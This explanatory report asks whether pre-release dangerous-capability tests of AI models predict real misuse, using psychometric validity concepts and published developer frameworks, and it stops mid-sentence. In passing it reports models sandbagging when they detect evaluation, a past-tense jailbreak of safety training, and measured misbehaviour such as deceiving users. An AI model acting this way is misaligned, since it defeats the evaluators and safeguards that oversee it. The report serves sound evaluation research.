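# Do Pre-Release Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities Predict Real-World Misuse?

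## What the tests are and what it would mean for them to predict harm

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them. These general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same skills could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, assess whether a model could help cause serious harm of this kind. Company staff, outside contractors and government institutes run them, and the results influence whether the public gets the model, when, and with what restrictions.

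People tend to read the results as forecasts. If a model does well on a test of virology knowledge, they take this as a sign that somebody may later misuse it. Checking such a forecast requires a record of the test results, a record of what people later did with the models, and a clear definition of what counts as a match between the two. Psychologists worked out how to define a match decades ago for school examinations and hiring tests, and most of their vocabulary applies here.

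### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials

Dangerous-capability evaluations come in three main forms. Baking bread can stand in for the dangerous subject here, because the tests take the same form whatever the subject.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to every model and score the same way each time. An item might read, "A loaf rose overnight and then collapsed in the oven. Was the most likely cause too little flour, too long a rise, too much salt or too small a tin?" Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they have well-known weaknesses. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a guide to judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, covers several of them. The model may have seen the answers during training, or it may pick up on a quirk of the questions, such as the longest option usually being right. Developers may also tune a model to the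 benchmark. And once most models score near the top, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, a problem that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries to find out what harmful help a model can give. In the baking version, the developer tells the model never to reveal a certain bakery's recipe, and a tester spends an afternoon trying to get it by rephrasing the request or asking for one ingredient at a time. Unlike a fixed list of questions, red-teaming lets testers follow up whatever looks promising, but the results depend heavily on who does the testing. According to Bengio and colleagues, the makeup of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can change the outcome, and a team that finds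 nothing has not shown that the risk is low. A company's own staff know the model best but may have reasons to play down what they find, while outsiders bring wider expertise but often have to sign nondisclosure agreements.

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only other resources, usually the internet. Researchers might recruit 100 people who have never baked, give all of them the internet and half of them the model as well, and count how many in each group bake an edible loaf within a week. Suppose 30 of the 50 people with the model succeed, and 20 of the 50 without it. The uplift, which is the difference between the two success rates, is 20 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, is 1.5.

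The comparison group makes such a trial informative. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers and the press noticed, but nobody had checked whether the students would have done as well with a search engine. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results.

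Every form of test depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompts, tools or further training. Small changes can matter. Goldstein and Sastry cite a finding that putting "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance. A poor result may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester did not find the right approach.

### From a test result to a release decision

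OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published rules for how it acts on its test results. The April 2025 version of these rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It sets two thresholds for each area. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones.

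Staff first write up what the tests found about the model's capabilities. A separate report covers its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, account bans and access limits that keep users from getting harmful help. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and judges how much risk remains. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's rules bar it from deploying a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. When a developer releases a model, it reports the test results and its risk judgment in a public document called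 a system card.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had led the company to place the model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a first for any of its models. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards. Such precautions cost money, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models.) The same article reported that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections that start with containing models during research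 and continue through staff use to public release.

Other developers have similarly tied test results to decisions, though the rules keep changing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first defined capability levels, required safeguards for each, and promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. It revised that policy substantially in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes rules for risk reports and their outside review.

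These decisions rely heavily on rule-out, which means using a poor test result as evidence that a model cannot give a certain kind of dangerous help. Suppose no model could help novices develop biological weapons unless it could answer basic laboratory questions. A model that failed those questions could then be released without special precautions against that danger. If it passed, its developer would lose that argument for safety but still wouldn't know whether the model could help novices in practice. People in the field therefore often say that testing "could not rule out" a danger. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

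Rule-out assumes that dangerous help really requires the tested skill, and that a model fails because it lacks the skill rather than because testers elicited it poorly. The second assumption has become harder to defend, since models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. Goldstein and Sastry describe a partial remedy, which is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. If it still fails, it is unlikely to manage the task as released. They also suggest a safety margin, under which a model that falls just short of the threshold counts as capable if later improvements could close the gap.

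### Concurrent and predictive validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the standard procedure for checking a test against an outcome, called the criterion. An investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same subjects, and computes the correlation between the two, a number between −1 and 1 that is zero when they have no linear relation. The study concerns predictive validity if the investigator measures the criterion some time after the test, and concurrent validity if both measurements happen at about the same time. In the paper's example, an employer gives workers a test with blocks and cares only whether the score predicts something useful, not how well they handle blocks. Safety officials likewise care whether a model can pass a virology quiz only because the result might predict harm.

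The testing organisation ACT (2017) explains that predictive and concurrent studies of hiring tests differ in how much time passes and in whether the people tested already hold the job. A company could use either kind to find out whether a reasoning test identifies good sales staff. In a concurrent study, it tests its current staff and compares their scores with their managers' ratings from the same week. In a predictive study, it tests applicants, hires people without looking at the scores, and compares the scores with the new employees' ratings a year later.

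The concurrent study takes a week and costs little, but current staff differ from applicants. The worst performers have left, so the company sees only a narrow range of ability, which can hide a real relation between scores and performance. Those who stayed have also learned on the job, which may have raised both their scores and their ratings. The two would then agree even if the test were no use for choosing among newcomers. For these reasons, testing professionals hold that concurrent evidence should not replace predictive evidence without a justification, such as past research showing that the two designs give the same answer in that field. Hiring researchers have had decades to build up such a record, compared with a few years for researchers studying dangerous AI capabilities.

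### When the criterion is measured, and what it is

Discussions of predictive validity often merge the question of when the investigator measures the criterion with the question of whether the criterion is another test or an event in the world. Cronbach and Meehl classed both kinds of criterion as concurrent, with the examples of a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation and a test that correlates with a psychiatric diagnosis. The distinction between the two kinds matters more for AI, because tests are plentiful and records of harm are scarce. The table gives one type of study for each combination of timing and kind of criterion.

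| | Criterion measured at about the same time | Criterion measured later |
|---|---|---|
| **Criterion is another test** | Run two biology benchmarks on the same models in the same month and correlate the scores | Compare benchmark scores at release with an uplift trial of the same models six months later |
| **Criterion is an event in the world** | Compare the current scores of released models with the misuse that providers are detecting now | Record scores before release, then count cases of misuse over the following year |

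An uplift trial counts as a test in this table even when its participants do physical work in a laboratory, because researchers choose the task and recruit the participants, none of whom intend harm.

When two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree, that is evidence of convergent validity. Calling one of them the criterion does not make it a better measure of danger. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with a test for "compulsive rigidity" that relied on counting dots in a standard figure. The obvious criterion was a psychiatrist's rating, but the psychiatrist might have rated a patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots might be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, and a correlation between the two would show only that both reflect some common factor. Two biology benchmarks might likewise agree because both measure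 hazardous knowledge, because both reward skill at multiple-choice questions, or because newer models are better at nearly everything.

A test can also predict a later test without predicting harm. Suppose a benchmark correlates 0.7 with the results of a later laboratory trial, and the trial results correlate 0.7 with actual harm. It is tempting to conclude that the benchmark must predict harm at least somewhat. For any three quantities A, B and C, however, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

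r(AB) × r(BC) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)]

If both correlations are 0.7, this gives a range of 0.49 ± 0.51, or −0.02 to 1. The benchmark and harm could therefore be unrelated even though both correlations are strong. Accordingly, Cronbach and Meehl accepted a new test as a substitute for an old one only when the two correlated so highly that they shared almost all their reliable variation.

Validity is also a property of how a score is interpreted and used, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Suppose a test flags ten of 20 models, including the only two that could really help a novice do something dangerous. The test works well as a trigger for precautions because it catches both dangerous models, although the other eight get safeguards they don't need. It is a poor measure of danger because four out of five flagged models are harmless, and it doesn't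 show how many people would try to misuse the other two. A developer could reasonably rely on the test to decide when to add safeguards, but a journalist would be wrong to cite the same score as an estimate of the coming harm.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues conclude that performance on pre-release tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", and call this the evaluation gap. They give three reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Benchmark performance is a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model will fail or every use people will find for it.

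There is fairly concrete evidence that benchmark scores can miss problems that appear in real use. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions found that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Another study found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well a person and the model would do together. This is directly relevant to misuse, because the usual worry is about a person using a model.

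Tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice. For example, a software agent may write code that works but still needs a lot of human work before anyone can use it. Tests can also understate what a model will do, because of sandbagging or because users find methods that no tester tried. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. So no single adjustment would correct every score.

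Bengio and colleagues cite studies of real use as evidence of a gap between test scores and real-world performance. These studies cover medical advice, software work and everyday conversation, and none compares a model's dangerous-capability score with later misuse of that model. They give good reason to doubt that scores predict performance outside the tests, but they leave open how far that doubt applies to weapons and cyberattacks.

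### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry sort evidence about misuse in a way that fits these distinctions. They ask whether a given system can serve a given harmful purpose at all (plausibility), how well it does so (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use). Red-teaming mostly provides evidence about plausibility. Evidence about performance comes from benchmarks, uplift trials, and estimates of how much time or money a system would save a criminal. Evidence about observed use comes from journalism, open-source research, incident databases, and AI companies' monitoring of their own services.

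Some performance studies come close to real-world conditions. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. Because the legislators did not know they were in a study, the result is good evidence that faked letters from constituents would get replies, though it does not show whether anyone is sending them.

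In this scheme, observed use covers what people use the system for, who they are and how often they use it. A forecast can be wrong about any of these. Testers might check whether a model can help terrorists devise a chemical weapon, while an actual group uses it to plan the timing and location of a conventional attack. Goldstein and Sastry give an example from the 1980s, when US government analysts worried that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. Evidence of use is also incomplete, because people who misuse a system try to keep it secret.

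## Why harm after release is hard to use as a yardstick

The most direct way to check a dangerous-capability evaluation would be to release the model, wait, and count the harm. Insurers can check their flood risk models in a similar way, by comparing them with records of floods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that nobody can yet do the same for AI catastrophes, because none has happened and near misses leave few good records. More frequent harms, such as fraud and hacking, do leave records, but the number of recorded cases depends on much more than the AI model's capabilities.

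### The parts of added harm

A simple formula separates the influences:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 people a year try a certain kind of online fraud. The model raises their success rate from 10% to 15%, and each success costs the victim $2,000. The model then adds 1,000 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $100,000, in harm a year. If ten times as many people try, the added harm is ten times as large, even though the model is no more capable.

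An uplift trial estimates only the term in brackets, and only for the people and tasks it samples. Students working on a harmless stand-in task may gain more or less from a model than a determined criminal would. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators be more specific about which attackers their tests are meant to represent.

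The formula uses the difference between the two success rates, whereas *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the ratio. A ratio is easier to compare across studies, but it can mislead about harm. A fivefold improvement could be a rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, which adds 0.4 successes per 1,000 attempts, or a rise from 10% to 50%, which adds 400.

The formula also assumes that the model changes neither the number of attempts nor the damage each success causes. If the model makes fraud look easy and 2,000 people try instead of 1,000, the harm doubles even if the success rate stays at 10%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by separately estimating the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, their chance of getting through the steps of the attack, and the damage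 if they do.

Even a clear trial result can leave the risk very uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by lone attackers. The model needs estimates of how many people have each level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would still be stopped, what share would try, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti supposes that a trial finds AI enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI can also help produce workable attack plans. With no new precautions, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, but the 90% range around the 1% estimate runs from 0.15% to about 13%. The supposed trial result is the same across that range, so the spread comes from the other assumptions.

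### Rare catastrophes

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in any given year is 0.3%, and uplift from AI raises it to 0.7%. (Expert estimates for biological attacks are roughly this size.) The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.997¹⁰, or 97.0%, at the lower rate and 0.993¹⁰, or 93.2%, at the higher one. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore 1.04 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end the decade 51% confident in the lower one. They would need more than 570 years without a catastrophe to consider the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one.

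A catastrophe would be more informative, but not decisive. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 2.3 times as high at the higher rate as at the lower rate, so a sceptic could still reasonably attribute one to bad luck.

Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. Ten years without an attack would have less than a 5% chance of happening only if the yearly probability of an attack were above about 26%.

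The same arithmetic applies to a test that finds nothing wrong. Such a result is stronger evidence when harm would have been common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a set of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. This result favours a rate of one harmful answer in 2,000 prompts over one in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1, but it favours one in 200 over one in 100 by nearly 14 to 1.

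Common harms are a much better yardstick than catastrophes. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly damage estimates then show no change, the modellers have good reason to review their work. This check could work for fraud or hacking within a year or two, but it would be little help in judging predictions about pandemics, because the people, skills and equipment involved are so different.

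### Safeguards that follow the score

Frequent harm brings a different problem, because developers respond to the test results. Consider three models with the same number of users:

| Test score | Incidents per million users without safeguards | Share that safeguards block | Incidents per million users that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| 60 | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| 90 | 9 | 90% | 0.9 |

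Test scores correlate perfectly with danger here, since every model's unprotected incident rate is a tenth of its score. Yet the correlation between the scores and the incidents that occur is −0.87. An analyst who saw only the first and last columns might conclude that the test was worthless, or even that higher scores meant safer models.

Developers' own rules make a pattern like this likely, because a high score triggers stronger safeguards. Medicine has the same difficulty. If a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with a high predicted risk of heart disease and the patient stays healthy, the prediction looks wrong. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), a paper on medical prediction models, calls this the prediction paradox.

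Updating the test with the new data can make things worse. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that a risk model refitted after doctors have begun acting on its scores estimates the risk that remains once they have intervened, rather than the original risk. A developer could make the same mistake by relaxing the safeguards on high-scoring models because those models cause few incidents.

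The cleanest solution would be to vary the safeguards and compare the resulting harm, but a developer could not safely switch off its bioweapons safeguards for a random half of its users. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) concludes that evaluations without such data estimate nothing meaningful, depend on strong assumptions, or give only best-case bounds.

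The remaining option is to adjust by calculation, dividing the incidents that occur by the share that safeguards let through. In the example, this gives the correct unprotected rates of 3, 6 and 9. But it only works if the blocking rate is accurate, and small errors matter most for the best-protected models. If an analyst believed that safeguards on the third model blocked 95% of incidents rather than 90%, the estimate of its unprotected rate would double from 9 to 18.

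Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, largely lack safeguards at the point of use, so their misuse might reflect their capabilities more directly. But no provider sees what people do with a copy running on their own computers.

Incident counts also depend on the number of users. If the third model had ten million users and the others one million each, the raw counts would be 3, 3 and 9, and the correlation with the scores would change from −0.87 to +0.87. Wider use also reveals behaviour that testing misses. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, 1,000 test prompts have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but ten million similar requests after release would produce about ten such answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this by measuring the low probabilities of such answers on a small set of prompts and extrapolating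 to the number of prompts expected in use.

### Chains of proxies

Since harm is so hard to measure, researchers often check a cheap test against a more realistic one and hope that the realistic one tracks harm. Suppose a benchmark correlates 0.7 with an uplift trial, and the trial correlates 0.5 with harm. The formula for three correlations puts the benchmark's correlation with harm in the range

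0.7 × 0.5 ± √[(1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.5²)] = 0.35 ± 0.62

or from −0.27 to 0.97. The benchmark could be an excellent predictor of harm or point slightly the wrong way.

The middle value, 0.35, is correct if the benchmark relates to harm only through whatever the trial measures. In that case, once we know a model's trial result, its benchmark score doesn't help us predict harm any better. This assumption can easily fail, because newer models tend to have higher benchmark scores and may also have stronger safeguards and more users. Stronger safeguards would push the correlation below 0.35, and more users would push it above if the study counted raw incidents.

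Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing one link of the chain directly, by measuring uplift on pairs of tasks, each made up of a safe proxy and the target it stands in for. They would accept proxies whose uplift correlates at least 0.25 with uplift on the target. They suggest starting with targets that are safe to study, then using a measure of task similarity to judge which proxies might work for dangerous ones. This would improve on choosing proxies by intuition, but 0.25 is a low threshold. If a trial's results correlated only 0.25 with harm, a benchmark that correlated 0.7 with the trial could have any correlation with harm from −0.52 to 0.87.

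### Detection, attribution and short-lived models

All of these calculations depend on an accurate count of incidents, but people see only the cases that someone detects and chooses to report. Suppose two companies' models are each misused 100 times. If one company looks hard and finds and publishes 60 cases, while the other finds and publishes ten, the first company's model will look six times as dangerous.

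Uneven detection can also make a bad test look good. If a developer watches a model more closely because it scored high, it will find more of that model's misuse. Higher scores will then go with more reported incidents, even if actual misuse is the same for every model. Safeguards bias the comparison in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried that developers may publicise their successes and not their failures. They were also concerned that incident records often lack detail about which tools the attacker used or what the AI did, and that sources disagree widely about the damage. They added that databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, even when other sources confirm that it did.

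Knowing that an attacker used AI doesn't establish whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Suppose investigators find 20 successful frauds in which the offender used a certain model. If 15 of the offenders would have succeeded anyway, the model added only five successes. Incident reports can't show how many would have succeeded without the model, because they describe only what happened.

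The answer also depends on what we assume the offender would have used instead. A government worried about AI in general might compare the model with a search engine. A company deciding whether to release one more model would want to compare it with models people can already get, and by that comparison the added harm could be much smaller.

Jackson and colleagues expect the baseline to become harder to find as attackers work AI into their operations in ways that are hard to see. Estimates of uplift might then have to come from trials with recruited participants. That would make the check partly circular, because an estimate of harm taken from a trial is not independent evidence that the trial predicts harm.

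Models also change faster than some harms develop. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with data from August 2025 to March 2026. Someone who spent a year preparing an attack could have used all four. The rate of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues measured often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions. Uplift trials also have trouble keeping up with these changes, because large ones can take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro and colleagues note.

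### What hiring research found about timing

Given these obstacles, it would be convenient to replace predictive studies with concurrent ones, as hiring researchers mostly can. Their main worry was range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study, such as current staff, cover too narrow a range of ability.

In 1981, Barrett, Phillips and Alexander reviewed the standard objections to concurrent studies, which test current staff rather than applicants. These objections included range restriction, job experience and differences in motivation. *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982* (Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues, 1984) reports that the review found these made little difference to the size of the correlations. The 1984 paper also pooled 366 correlations between hiring tests and job outcomes from 99 articles. The average was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30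 in predictive studies where employers hired without looking at the scores, and 0.26 in predictive studies where employers used the scores to choose whom to hire.

Researchers still disagree about how to correct for range restriction. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected by applying the amount of restriction found in predictive studies to concurrent ones, where it is usually small. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80% of the studies in these reviews were concurrent. Partly for this reason, their estimate of how well tests of general mental ability predict job performance was 0.31, compared with 0.51 in the most widely cited earlier summary.

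*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replies that there is no compelling evidence that the two designs differ in this way. It puts the spread of cognitive test scores among staff at around 70% of the spread among applicants, whereas Sackett and colleagues expect 90% or more in concurrent studies. Under the standard formula for direct selection on the test, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.37 at 70% and 0.46 at 90%.

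The agreement between the two designs in hiring research offers limited reassurance about AI, because both designs measured job performance, only at different times. An AI study done at release usually compares one test with another, so waiting to measure harm would change what is measured as well as when. The hiring studies didn't test the effect of changing what is measured.

The hiring studies most like AI testing are those in which employers used the scores to make decisions, and these had the lowest average. AI developers also use test scores to decide which models to release and how to restrict them. If they hold back the most dangerous models, any study of released models will cover a narrower range of danger than the tests did.

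### What a rule-out has to assume

With so little usable evidence about harm, it makes sense that developers rely on rule-out. If a model doesn't improve anyone's chance of success, the term in brackets is zero. The added harm is then also zero, however many people try and however much damage each success would do, provided the model doesn't attract more attackers. Developers can make this argument without estimating the number of terrorists, but they have to make some strong assumptions about the tests.

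*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three assumptions behind evaluations of existing models: that evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm, that the tested skill is necessary for causing it, and that elicitation was good enough. It argues that regulators should make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and should halt development if the justification is inadequate.

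Barnett and Thiergart's follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives an example of poor elicitation. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish the least a model can do but not the most.

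For misuse, though, evaluators only need to draw out more of a model's dangerous abilities than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because evaluators can work with versions that have no safety training or train the model further on the dangerous task. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and a government with large resources might outdo them anyway.

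Safety arguments about future models also depend on milder skills appearing as warning signs before the dangerous capability does. The milder skill must be a prerequisite for the dangerous one, the gap between them must be large enough, and evaluators must test often enough to catch the milder skill first. If one underlying improvement produced both skills at once, there would be no warning. Barnett and Thiergart note that a good forecasting record could give some confidence here, but that none existed when they wrote.

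Harm data could help test these assumptions, because a single well-documented attack that succeeded only with help from a model that had failed the proxy tasks would refute a rule-out. Years without a successful attack do little to confirm one.

### What a predictive study would need

In a true predictive study, the developer would record each model's scores before release, along with a specific prediction such as "between two and five confirmed account break-ins per million users in the first year". Otherwise it would be too easy to decide afterwards which of a dozen scores had mattered.

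The study would also have to define the harm in advance, including what counts as a case, how long to wait, and how to judge whether AI made a difference. Investigators would have to look equally hard for misuse of every model, ideally by having the same outside team review a random sample of activity from each. They would also need the number of users for each model and a separate estimate of how much misuse its safeguards blocked.

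The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues meets several of these conditions, though it predicts misbehaviour by the model rather than harm. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned content or deceiving the user. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

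Across 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were more accurate than that simple forecast in eight of 11 categories. The largest error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which occurred 21 times as often as predicted. A study of harm should include the same kind of simple comparison, since a test has incremental validity only if it improves on what people could have guessed without it.

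A harm study would also need many models. If the true correlation between scores and harm were 0.35, researchers would need about 62 models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Models from the same company often have much in common, so researchers would probably need more.

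## How far dangerous-capability benchmarks agree with other tests

Few usable records of harm exist, so several groups have compared benchmarks with each other instead. They have found fairly consistently that models that score higher on tests of dangerous scientific knowledge also do better at almost everything else. These scores are much weaker predictors of whether a model will provide that knowledge to users.

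### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

Much of this evidence concerns the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Each has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely WMDP and other safety benchmarks follow general ability. They combined models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge into one general score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Among chat models, it captured about 71% of that variation. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares only the models' rankings, between the general score and each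 safety benchmark.

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked models' general ability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores on those benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

WMDP scores were especially strongly correlated with general ability. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, so correct answers on WMDP lowered a model's score. The correlations with general ability were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity, meaning that more capable models tended to answer more of the hazardous questions correctly. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

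Ren and colleagues did not consider WMDP's correlation with general capability a flaw. They thought it obvious that more capable models would know more hazardous facts, and a developer can't present capability gains as safety progress ("safetywashing") if a better model gets a worse safety score. But because of this correlation, anyone trying to forecast misuse may learn little from WMDP that they couldn't learn from an ordinary benchmark.

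### Agreement within and between concepts

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made a larger comparison, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators said it measured. Four labels were for capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven for safety, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the middling ones, and four on which the rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. They computed the Spearman correlation for every pair of the remaining 48. If the labels are meaningful, two benchmarks with the same label should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and two with different labels should agree less.

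Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed with each other. The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks, and many pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap was larger among later models (0.38) than among those released before October 2024 (0.21), so older, weaker models do not explain it.

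Except for summarisation, benchmarks labelled as testing different capabilities agreed with each other as well as benchmarks labelled as testing the same one. A reasoning benchmark that agrees with other reasoning benchmarks may therefore be measuring general ability rather than reasoning in particular.

Desai and colleagues also caution that low agreement among safety benchmarks does not show that they were badly built, because a safety concept may have several parts that need not be correlated. They compare this to the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health. A baby can do well on one sign and badly on another without either measurement being wrong.

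These averages reveal little about dangerous-capability benchmarks, because WMDP was the only one in the study. Desai and colleagues grouped it under the safety label "unsafe behavior" with a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a set of questions about advanced AI risks. There is no obvious reason for a model's knowledge of pathogens to match its tendency to flatter people. The study also can't show whether two biology benchmarks would agree.

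Its results do fit the earlier finding about general ability. Benchmarks labelled "unsafe behavior" correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. The correlation with capability was negative because higher scores on the unsafe-behaviour benchmarks again meant safer. Desai and colleagues then reversed this scoring and tried to predict individual answers on pairs of benchmarks, first assuming one underlying ability per model and then a separate ability for each benchmark. Adding the second ability improved predictions by only 0.016 for pairs of one unsafe-behaviour and one capability benchmark, and by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1.

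Scoring method also affects how well benchmarks agree. In one analysis, sharing a score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept (0.275 against 0.138). The main divide was between benchmarks graded by an AI model and those with a fixed answer key. A multiple-choice virology quiz and an AI-graded virology exercise could therefore disagree partly because of how they are graded.

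### When refusals look like ignorance

A low multiple-choice score can also reflect a model's refusal to answer rather than a lack of knowledge. Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions in their sample. Even if the model had answered all the other questions correctly, it would have scored only 33.4%, not far above guessing.

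Refusals affect scores much less for some open-weight models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP results for four models, with biology scores from 78% to 86%. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three refused none. Differences among these four models therefore mostly reflect knowledge, but adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the comparison partly about safeguards. To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer would need to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

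### What a benchmark adds to a general index

If a biology benchmark and a general capability index rank models almost identically, a developer may not need both. That depends on the benchmark's incremental validity. Suppose the benchmark and the index each correlate 0.5 with some outcome, and 0.9 with each other. The index alone explains 0.5², or 25%, of the variation in the outcome. The share that the two explain together is

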